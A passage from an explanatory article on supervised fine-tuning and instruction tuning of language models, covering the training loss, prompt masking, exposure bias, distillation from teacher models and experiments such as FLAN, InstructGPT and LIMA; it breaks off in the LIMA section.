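# Supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning: the objective, the cost of demonstrations and the use of teacher models

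## What supervised fine-tuning and instruction tuning are

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the further training of a language model on pairs of prompts and answers that its developers have chosen. The model has already learned to predict text from a very large general collection, and fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a far smaller set. Instruction tuning, the best-known use of SFT, pairs many kinds of requests with good answers. Developers want the model to also follow requests that were not in its training data. At first people wrote most of the answers, but developers now take many from other language models.

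### Tokens, pretraining and the base model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model small enough to run on a consumer's own machine, describes a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, of which 200,000 stand for ordinary text and 2,048 are special tokens that developers use as markers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

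The model learns these probabilities during pretraining. It predicts each token of a passage from the tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the token that really came next more probable. The text already contains the right answers, so nobody has to mark them by hand, and the collections can therefore be very large. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens for a family of models whose training data they publish in full. The model that results from pretraining is called a base model.

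A base model continues text, and a request is just more text to continue. A draft textbook chapter, *Post-training* (2025), reprints an example in which an early GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. The model output "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, said GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request came from a random webpage, according to Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). On a webpage, such a line may well appear in a list of essay topics or exercises, so the model may continue with another line of the same sort. A tuned model answers the request. InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

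The base model can often give the explanation if the prompt is text that an explanation would naturally follow, such as the opening of a story in which a teacher begins telling her class about gravity. Worked examples in the prompt also help. GPT-3's accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 64.3% without examples to 71.2% with them (cited in Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so the user has to supply this extra text every time. Fine-tuning changes the weights so that the plain request is enough.

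### Fine-tuning on requests and answers

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training a pretrained model on prompt-response pairs with the next-token-prediction loss. The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, is the same as in pretraining, but the text differs. The response in each pair is called the completion, and a completion that somebody wrote to show the desired behaviour is a demonstration. In lecture slides from Stanford (2026), the demonstration for the moon-landing request is a short account of a giant rocket ship that carried astronauts to the moon, where they walked about before coming home.

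Instruction tuning is one use of supervised fine-tuning, though many writers use the two terms interchangeably. A developer can also fine-tune a model on a single narrow task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative, without making it any better at following other requests. Fine-tuning can also teach more than instruction following. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning stage that covers reasoning and multi-step work with software tools. The method is the same in all these cases, and the choice of training pairs determines what the model learns to do.

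Instruction tuning has two origins, one of them academic. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 public datasets of language tasks such as translation and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates for each that turned its rows into plain-English requests with answers. They called the model trained on these examples FLAN and the procedure instruction tuning. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021) built a model called T0 in much the same way, with prompts from 36 contributors at 24 institutions. Both groups wanted to know whether a model could perform kinds of task that they had kept out of the training set.

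The other origin is commercial. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs for InstructGPT. The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors. Customers' requests differed from the tasks in academic datasets. In the sample that the contractors sorted by type, 45.6% of requests called for open-ended writing and only 3.5% for classification. A researcher can look up the right answer to a classification task, but for a prompt like the paper's example of a short story about a bear at the beach, somebody has to decide what a good answer looks like and then write it.

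### What a training pair looks like to the model

Web text has no fixed speakers, so a developer who wants a model to hold a conversation needs a way to mark who is speaking. The usual way is a chat template, which turns the messages of a conversation into one sequence of tokens. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the online textbook RLHF Book describes the common form. Each message has one of three roles: "system" for standing instructions that the user normally does not see, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. A special marker and the name of the role open each message, and another marker closes it.

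For the gravity request, the sequence might start with the system's turn, which consists of an opening marker, the sentence "You are a patient tutor" and a closing marker. The user's turn follows, with its own markers around "Explain gravity to a child". The assistant's turn has an opening marker, the demonstration "The Earth pulls everything towards it. That is why a ball comes down again when you throw it up." and the end-of-answer token. The prompt is everything before the demonstration, and the completion is the demonstration together with its end token.

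The model receives the whole sequence during training, but developers usually count only its errors on the completion. This practice, called prompt masking, is meant to teach the model to write answers and not users' questions. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues treat it as the convention in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, though they doubt that it is the best choice. If a conversation has several replies, the developer must also decide whether to count the errors on every assistant turn or only on the last.

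Every completion in the training set ends with an end-of-answer token, so the tuned model learns to assign this token a high probability where an answer is complete, and the software stops generating when it appears. Without the token, a model that had learned to answer might never learn to stop. The template signals where an answer should begin. When a person uses the finished model, the software wraps the request in the same markers used in training and ends the prompt just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Because the model was trained on thousands of such sequences, the most probable continuation is an answer.

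A training script that accompanies RLHF Book shows this in a model with one billion parameters, or weights. Before training, the base model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred updates on a small human-written dataset, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops. According to the book, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is typically ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

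### Reinforcement learning and the order of training

A demonstration shows the model what to write, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) only scores answers that the model samples itself. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare several answers to a prompt, and a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer. Its predictions serve as the score. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses this method for open-ended quality, where no automatic check exists, but it uses a ready-made reward model and collects no new human judgments. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that takes less compute, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or freshly sampled answers.

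Where an automatic check exists, developers can use its result as the score, which is then called a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists typical checks: whether a mathematical answer matches the known one, whether a program passes its tests, and whether an agent found the fact it was looking for. This training doesn't require anyone to write example solutions, but someone still has to supply the tasks and the checks.

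Supervised fine-tuning is normally the first training step applied to a base model. RLHF Book says this is because most later steps cannot run on a model without some basic ability to follow instructions. If every sampled answer to the gravity request is another list of requests, labelers have nothing worth comparing. The InstructGPT team fine-tuned on demonstrations, then trained a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning. For their reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues used fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

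Supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT model took little more than a thousandth of the computation used for pretraining. Türkoğlu reports that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. He points out that these figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels.

The standard order has exceptions. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and Ettinger and colleagues released RL-Zero variants of Olmo 3 that also go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The stages have also become less distinct. The Olmo 3 team added a stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning, called "midtraining", and deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in it. They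 call the resulting model a base model, although in the strict sense a base model has learned only from ordinary text. This matters to anyone who concludes from an experiment that a later stage taught the model to follow instructions.

### Teachers, students and distillation

Demonstrations can also come from a model. In distillation, one model (the teacher) supplies the training signal for another (the student), which is often smaller. The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on answers the teacher wrote, just as one would on answers written by people. The student can also be trained on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities carry much more information per token than a written answer does, because they cover the alternatives as well as the token that was chosen.

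According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta's developers used both methods to train Muse Glimmer, with a much larger model, Muse Spark, as the teacher. For the first 95% of pretraining, they trained the student to match the teacher's recorded scores for its top 256 candidates at each token. For later stages, they collected the teacher's worked solutions to tasks and kept those whose reward passed a threshold, a form of rejection sampling. They also removed examples that revealed the teacher's name, so the student would not learn the wrong identity.

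On-policy distillation came after fine-tuning. The student generates the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next token. "On-policy" means that the text comes from the model being trained; answers from a person or another model are off-policy. A student trained only on its teacher's polished answers has had little practice in continuing from its own mistakes, which it will have to do in use. A student can also have several teachers. The developers of Solar Open 2 trained twelve specialist models, for coding, office work and other fields, and then distilled all twelve into a single model.

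### Three questions for the evidence

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, suggested that the model's training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. It argued that the procedure could teach little that was new because it used less than 2% of pretraining's compute and data. The argument is plausible but indirect, since a small amount of training may still alter a model in ways that matter. If it holds, a modest set of well-chosen answers should be enough, but if the training examples also add abilities or unintended habits, their content needs far more care.

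Almost any literate adult can write a demonstration that explains gravity to a child, but far fewer people can write a correct proof of a hard theorem or repair a large program, and their time is expensive. Using a teacher model is the obvious way to avoid that expense, but someone has to train the teacher first, and the student can learn its mistakes along with its skills. Meta's filter kept the answers that earned a high reward, which helps only as far as the reward is right. It is unclear who can check the teacher's answers on tasks that few people could have demonstrated themselves.

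## What the training objective rewards: the theory

In supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens in the demonstrations. The loss has no term for truth or usefulness, so these qualities enter training only through the choice of demonstrations. Several strengths and weaknesses of fine-tuned models follow from the loss formula alone, and others appear when the model has to continue from its own text.

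### The loss for one answer

Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the completion. The loss for one training pair is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model assigns to token yₜ after the prompt x and the earlier completion tokens. The sum runs over the completion tokens, and the logarithm is natural. Pretraining uses the same formula but sums over every token of the text, because there is no prompt to mask.

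Suppose the prompt asks what a ball does when you let go of it, and the demonstration is "It falls". Each word is one token, and a third token marks the end of the answer. Before training, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 1.609, 0.693 and 2.303, which total 4.61. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, the total drops to 0.26. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the model would produce this exact answer once in 100 attempts before training and about three times in four afterwards.

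Training software usually reports the average loss rather than the sum. The conventional form given by Chatterjee and colleagues divides the total loss by the number of completion tokens in the whole dataset, so a 500-token answer has ten times as much influence as a 50-token one.

The network's last layer outputs one score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their total. The loss on one token is therefore minus the target's logit plus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentials. If p is the probability the model gives a token, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1 for the target and p for any other token. Training moves against the gradient, so a step pushes the target's logit up in proportion to 1 − p and pushes each other logit down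 in proportion to that token's probability.

The end-of-answer token in the example had a probability of 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that only two other tokens compete with it: "to" at 0.6, as in "It falls to the ground", and a full stop at 0.3. If a step of size 1 could act directly on the logits, it would raise the end token's logit by 0.9 and lower the others by 0.6 and 0.3. The new probabilities would be about 0.31 for the end token, 0.41 for "to" and 0.28 for the full stop. The increase in the target's logit shrinks as the target becomes more probable, and is only 0.05 at a probability of 0.95.

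A real training step changes the network's weights, and the model uses the same weights for every prediction. Training on one request therefore also changes the answers to other requests. The formula doesn't determine whether those changes help, so researchers have to test that experimentally.

### Matching the demonstrator

Summed over a whole dataset, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the completions together. The weights with the lowest loss are therefore those that make the demonstrations most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the same fact to analyse imitation learning, which is learning a task from examples of somebody doing it. Supervised fine-tuning is a case of behavior cloning, the simplest approach to imitation learning, in which the model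 learns to predict the expert's next action.

Maximum likelihood has a second description that makes its effects easier to see. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the demonstrator would answer x with y. With more and more demonstrations, the average loss approaches

E[−log p(y | x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

where the average is over the demonstrator's answers. The entropy H(q) measures how varied those answers are, and training the model cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from demonstrator to model, the average of log(q/p) over the demonstrator's answers. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Minimising the loss therefore means minimising this divergence. Researchers call it the forward KL because the average runs over the demonstrator's answers and not the model's.

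The forward KL becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to an answer the demonstrator gives. Probability on answers the demonstrator never gives increases the forward KL only by leaving less for the answers the demonstrator does give. A model that cannot match the demonstrator exactly will therefore tend to spread its probability across everything in the demonstrations, even if it also gives some probability to answers that nobody would write.

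Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee for training on a finite number of demonstrations, n. They assume that one model in a finite set Π of candidates matches the demonstrator. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the trained model and the demonstrator is at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n. Like the KL divergence, the Hellinger distance measures the gap between two distributions, but it cannot become infinite.

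A model that matches its demonstrators also reproduces their mistakes. Suppose that people answering a type of question give the wrong date 10% of the time, and nothing in the prompt shows when they will. A model that gives the right date a probability of 0.99 and the wrong one 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47 on these answers. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.33, so the loss favours the less accurate model. Always choosing the most probable token when generating text removes errors that are rare and scattered, but not errors that most demonstrators share.

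The same holds for style. If half the writers are brief and half are chatty, the model with the lowest loss is brief half the time and chatty the other half. It will usually keep to one style within an answer, because it predicts each token from the ones before it, but a user cannot tell in advance which style they will get.

The loss also does not rank the answers that the demonstrator did not give. "It falls to the ground" is as good an answer as "It falls", yet in the example above the step took more probability from "to" than from anything else. It would have taken exactly as much from a false continuation with the same probability. Developers can express a preference only by choosing which answers go into the dataset and how often they appear.

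Every completion token in an answer has the same weight in the sum. In a long solution to a maths problem, a few tokens may determine whether the model accepts its result or checks it again, while hundreds of others carry out routine steps. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this imbalance is why fine-tuned models readily write phrases such as "Let me recheck" but seldom correct anything. They cite an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which fine-tuned models turned a wrong answer into a right one only 3–5% of the time, regardless of the share of corrections in the training data.

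Zhao and colleagues prove their result for a penalty used in reinforcement learning, which sums a KL term over every token. An attempt at a solution contributes one term per token, whereas the decision to stop or try again contributes a single term. They extend the result to supervised fine-tuning because its loss has a similar form, and they test their framework only on arithmetic. Counting terms also overstates the imbalance, because a routine token that the model already predicts with a probability of 0.99 produces almost no gradient, while a decisive token at 0.1 produces a large one.

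### Writing from one's own text

In training, the model predicts each token after a prefix the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues from its own output. Once it has written something the demonstrator would not have written, it must continue from a kind of text that may be absent from its training data. This mismatch is called exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the intrinsic limitations of the standard method.

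Even a small chance of deviating at each token compounds over a long answer. If the model has a 1% chance of leaving the demonstrated path at each token, a 500-token answer has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of staying on it. With a 0.1% chance per token, the figure is 61%. A deviation is not always an error, since the model may only have picked a synonym. The calculation assumes that deviations are independent and equally likely at every token, which is unlikely in real text.

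Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how serious the problem can become. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the learner is still on the expert's path, H the number of steps, and 1 the maximum loss per step. In the worst case, a learner that makes one mistake never recovers and incurs loss on every remaining step, for a total of up to H. There are H chances to make that first mistake, so the expected extra loss can reach the order of εH². If the learner could always recover at once, it would be about εH. For 500 steps and an ε of 0.0001, the quadratic bound is 25 and the linear one is 0.05.

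Foster and colleagues note that the quadratic bound is tight, because a problem with only three states reaches it. One remedy is to let the learner act and have the expert give the correct action at each step. This requires an expert who is available throughout training. On-policy distillation applies the same idea with a teacher model as the expert.

Foster and colleagues prove, however, that the worst-case dependence on length disappears under three conditions, even for a learner that only sees fixed demonstrations. The model must be able to represent the demonstrator exactly. It must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that longer answers do not require more parameters. Finally, the total reward for an answer must stay within a fixed range R, however long the answer is, as it does when a solution gets a single mark for being right or wrong.

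If the demonstrator also gives the same answer to the same prompt every time, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected reward of the trained model falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The length H does not appear in the bound because the proof compares whole answers rather than single steps. The model's text and the demonstrator's are identical until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere is the same whichever of them is writing. Any disagreement lowers the total reward by at most R. Because the log loss fits the probability of the whole answer, it directly limits the chance of a disagreement. The older analysis started from an error rate per step and had to allow for that error H times.

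People don't always answer the same prompt the same way. When demonstrators' answers vary like this, the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The guarantee still doesn't depend on length when the total reward is bounded. If each step earns its own reward and the total can grow with length, the number of demonstrations needed grows with H² again. Foster and colleagues show that no method avoids this in general, even one that consults the expert during training.

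They also ran experiments that varied the length of the task. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as the task became longer, and in the game it narrowed slightly. Small tests of language generation gave a similar but, by their account, more nuanced result.

For language models, the doubtful condition is that the model can represent the demonstrator. A person writing an answer may look something up, use a calculator or remember a conversation, and none of this is in the prompt. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when no available model matches the demonstrator, next-token prediction can multiply the unavoidable error by a factor that grows in proportion to the answer's length. The paper suggests that an efficient method is unlikely to do much better in the worst case, but it also questions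 whether its definition of mismatch suits language modelling. A long answer can thus greatly increase the error caused by a poor match between model and demonstrator, though length is not a problem in itself.

### The same gradient as a policy gradient

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch by training on answers that the model samples itself. To compare it with supervised fine-tuning, it is useful to write both gradients in the same form. Let p(y | x) now be the probability of a whole completion and r(x, y) its reward. Reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

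E[r(x, y) ∇ log p(y | x)]

where the average is over the model's own answers. This is the policy gradient, "policy" being the usual word for a model that chooses actions.

For a demonstration d, supervised fine-tuning moves the weights in the direction ∇ log p(d | x), and this involves no sampling at all. But it is possible to write it as an average over the model's own answers. Multiply and divide by the probability of each answer, and use an indicator 1[y = d], which is 1 if the answer is exactly the demonstration and 0 otherwise:

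∇ log p(d | x) = Σ p(y | x) · (1[y = d] / p(y | x)) · ∇ log p(y | x)

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and every term is zero except the one for the demonstration, where the two probabilities cancel. The right-hand side is a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for an exact match and an additional weight of 1/p. The three-token answer from the earlier example had a probability of 0.01 before training, so its weight was 100. After training, its probability is 0.77 and its weight is 1.3.

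Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive this identity in *On the Generalization of SFT* and argue that the factor 1/p is why fine-tuned models tend to generalise less well than models trained by reinforcement learning. They argue that it gives too much weight to completions with low probability under the model, which makes training unstable and makes the model more likely to memorise those completions.

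The identity is exact, but it doesn't prove that much. Fine-tuning trains on the demonstration directly, without the model having to sample it, and the weight of 100 only offsets the one-in-100 chance that the model would. The gradient formula also shows that the push on any one logit stays below 1. The identity does show that reinforcement learning strengthens a good answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it, whereas fine-tuning pulls the model towards every demonstration, however unlikely the model is to produce it. This can be harmful if the demonstration differs from the model's own answer only in wording, but it is what a developer wants if the model lacks the right answer altogether.

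### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu and colleagues propose Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which cancels the factor 1/p by multiplying the loss on each token by the token's probability p. DFT treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. Since p ∇ log p equals ∇p, the method raises the sum of the token probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms. The push on the target's logit changes from 1 − p to p(1 − p). For a token with probability 0.5, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.25. For a token with probability 0.01, it falls from 0.99 to about 0.01, so the token has almost no effect on training.

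The older focal loss instead reduces the weight of examples a model already gets right, so training concentrates on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues justify reversing this by arguing that large language models are now more likely to overfit than underfit.

They trained five models on 100,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions and tested them on five sets of mathematical problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

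| Model | Before training | Standard fine-tuning | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

DFT did better than standard fine-tuning for every model. On the olympiad problems, standard fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%. On HumanEval, a test of short programs, a 7-billion-parameter coding model fell from 62.2% to 54.9% with the standard loss and rose to 67.7% with DFT. DFT also did better when Wu and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen model on its own correct solutions instead of solutions from an outside source. The average was 35.43% with DFT and 23.97% with the standard loss.

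These results support giving less weight to unlikely tokens, but they are weaker evidence for the theory behind the method. The derivation concerns whole answers, and the probability of a whole answer is too small to use as a multiplier. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, the probability of a 500-token answer would be about 10⁻²³. When Wu and colleagues tried using the whole answer's probability, the smallest Qwen model ended at 15.75%, slightly below where it started. The gains came only from applying the multiplier to each token separately, which the derivation does not strictly justify.

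The training tokens that still had the lowest probabilities after DFT were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. One plausible reading is that much of the training under the standard loss goes into fitting the demonstrator's choice of connecting words, while DFT does little to fit them.

DFT is clearly weak at teaching new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that real users asked, standard fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. A model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it does not know, and DFT gives such tokens almost no weight in training. The method therefore depends on the model already being fairly competent. Wu and colleagues did not test it on larger models, so its value for the largest systems is unknown.

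Many other methods reweight tokens or whole examples, some in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues describe some that train only on high-probability tokens and others that keep only the tokens with the highest loss. They point out that all such rules share a difficulty, because a low probability may mark either a hard reasoning step or noise. Some newer methods also use the entropy of the model's prediction. If the prediction is concentrated on one token and the demonstration has another, the mismatch may be an error worth correcting, whereas a spread-out prediction may only mean that several wordings are acceptable.

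### Counting the prompt tokens

Prompt masking is a simpler form of weighting that gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 and completion tokens a weight of 1. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka stresses that the mask removes prompt tokens only as prediction targets. The model still receives the prompt as input, and errors on the answer still change how the network processes the prompt. In his example, the prompt has 1,000 tokens and the answer has 50, so without a mask about 95% of the terms in the loss would come from the prompt.

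Some developers give the prompt tokens a weight between 0 and 1 in the loss. In theory, this should not change the ideal answer probabilities, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. The probability of the full sequence is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt, so the prompt terms only add a second thing to learn. Any benefit must come from the limits of real training, such as a tendency to overfit a small dataset.

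Huerta-Enochian and Ko (*Instruction Fine-Tuning: Does Prompt Loss Matter?*, 2024) tested ten prompt weights from 0 to 1. They trained two LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets and evaluated each of the 60 resulting models on 13 benchmarks. In two datasets, the completions were on average several times as long as the prompts. The researchers made the third by reversing examples, so that the model received an answer and had to predict the request, and its completions were only 0.08 times as long as its prompts.

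The prompt weight had a significant effect only for the dataset with short completions. Weights between 0.01 and 0.5 gave the best results on multiple-choice questions and short answers, and a weight near 1.0 was best for long answers. The best weight added around 20 percentage points on long answers but less than two on the other tasks. Full masking almost always scored lowest on the seven benchmarks with a clear pattern, while the six translation benchmarks had no clear pattern. A curve fitted to all the scores peaked at a weight of 0.242.

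The usual explanation for using a small prompt weight was that it makes training more stable. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small weights made the loss fluctuate more, though they also kept the model closer to its original parameters. With large weights, the model memorised fewer of the training answers. However, they used a single random seed, and their statistical models for the two datasets with long completions did not converge properly, so the lack of a clear effect on those datasets is weak evidence that none exists.

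Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared full masking with a weight of 1 on all instruction tokens except the fixed template tokens. They also found the greatest benefit with long prompts and short answers. On one such dataset, with 13,533 examples, including the instructions in the loss raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model from only 4.42% to 9.78%. The benefit grew as they trained on smaller samples of a large dataset, keeping the prompts about ten times as long as the answers.

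A small training set is not enough on its own, though. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples, the same score barely changed, from 33.06% to 32.94%. The losses on LIMA do fit the overfitting explanation. Counting the instructions in the loss raised the average loss on the training answers from 1.37 to 1.45 but lowered it on answers from another dataset from 1.32 to 1.17. Shi and colleagues also tried a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty preserved performance on standard language tasks but removed nearly all of the gain in following instructions, so the benefit of counting the instructions is not simply that the model changes less.

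Chatterjee and colleagues varied the weights of both the prompt and the answer, training 525 models in all. Standard masking never gave the best average result in any of their 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best weights improved on it by 6.55% on average. But they chose those weights from 35 candidates using the same benchmarks on which they reported the gain, so the figure is too optimistic. Some of the candidates also differ only in the scale of the loss. When the prompt weight is zero, lowering the answer weight from 1 to 0.4 multiplies the entire loss by a constant, which doesn't change which answers give the lowest loss.

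Their largest gain, about 20%, came on a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset, where completions are much longer than prompts. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found no clear effect on similar data. The disagreement is hard to resolve because the two studies used different models and benchmarks, and only one varied the answer weight. The case for counting the prompt is strongest where answers are short and examples are few, because two independent studies found a benefit there and both saw less overfitting.

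## Fine-tuning experiments: which data make a model follow instructions

Researchers study how the choice of demonstrations affects a model by training the same base model on different sets of examples and comparing how the resulting models behave. The best-known claims come from experiments done between 2021 and 2023. Later work supports some of these claims and shows that others hold only for particular kinds of tasks.

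### Tasks kept out of training

Wei and colleagues tested whether FLAN could perform kinds of task it had not trained on. They sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type and tested the model on one cluster after training it on the others, so each test cluster needed its own training run. They also left closely related datasets out of training, such as the paraphrase datasets when the test was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Holding out single datasets would have been a weaker test, because a model trained on several inference datasets has already practised the task in the next one.

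Instruction tuning improved the 137-billion-parameter base model on most datasets. The tuned model, FLAN, scored higher than the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, with no worked examples in either model's prompt. However, FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks written as unfinished sentences. Instructions add little to these tasks because an unfinished sentence already gives the model text to continue.

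Wei and colleagues then trained on between one and seven clusters and tested on three others. The average score rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not levelled off at seven. Sanh, Webson and colleagues, who built T0 and held out four types of task at once, also found that more training data sets helped. Median accuracy on five held-out datasets rose when they went from 39 training datasets to 49, and again at 55. Using an average of 5.7 differently worded prompts per dataset instead of one also raised the median on 8 of 11 held-out datasets.

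Google later trained Flan-PaLM on many more tasks. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists 1,836 training tasks and an average improvement of 9.4% across test tasks. The training data also included written-out reasoning, so the number of tasks may not explain the whole gain.

The two original studies found different results on whether instruction tuning helps small models. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, tuning improved models of 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse. They suggested that the training tasks used up a small model's capacity. Sanh and colleagues found gains with only 3 billion parameters. They suggested that their more varied prompts and a different kind of pretraining, in which the model fills in missing pieces of text, might explain the difference. Neither group ran an experiment to tell these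 explanations apart.

It is also unclear how much the instructions themselves contribute. When Wei and colleagues trained a model on inputs and outputs without instructions, it did much worse on held-out tasks. But they tested it with full instructions, a format it had never trained on, which may explain part of the drop. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) cut the task definitions down to a list of the allowed answers in one version of the training data, and kept the definitions but gave examples with wrong answers in another. Models trained on either version did about as well as models trained on the original data.

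Kung and Peng also tried random guessing on classification tasks. It scored 42.6%, compared with 43% for a model tuned on a small amount of data and 30% for the untuned model. Some of the early gains on such tasks may therefore come from learning to reply with one of the permitted labels, which is useful but much less than understanding the request.

### Requests from customers

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on requests from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training, and asked contractors which answers they preferred. GPT-3 given only the request ranked last. Putting worked examples before the request helped, supervised fine-tuning on the 13,000 prompts helped more, and adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning gave the best results. The contractors preferred the largest final model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time.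 Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

The same team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and separately on about a million from T0. Both models did roughly as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but worse than the model tuned on 13,000 demonstrations. The contractors preferred the FLAN version to the demonstration-tuned model 29.8% of the time, and the T0 version 26.8% of the time.

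Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons. Academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. They also thought such datasets could not easily match the variety of real users' inputs.

The comparison shows that examples close to the intended use can be far more useful than a larger number of unsuitable ones. This doesn't mean FLAN's examples are poor in general, because the test prompts came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts and so favoured its data. A test made up of classification tasks might have reversed the result.

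The InstructGPT team trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations, although the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first. Human ratings and reward-model scores improved with the extra epochs. The held-out loss measures the probability the model assigns to one contractor's exact words, so a model can become worse at predicting those words and still write a better answer of its own.

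More recent evidence for repetition comes from problems with definite answers. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports experiments on the base models Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, with the number of weight updates held fixed. Training for more epochs on fewer worked solutions gave better results on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions than training for fewer epochs on more solutions. A developer with a small set of good demonstrations may therefore gain more from repeating them than from collecting others, at least for long written reasoning.

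### A thousand examples

The best-known test of how few examples are enough is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from an academic collection, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. The requests covered many subjects, while the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

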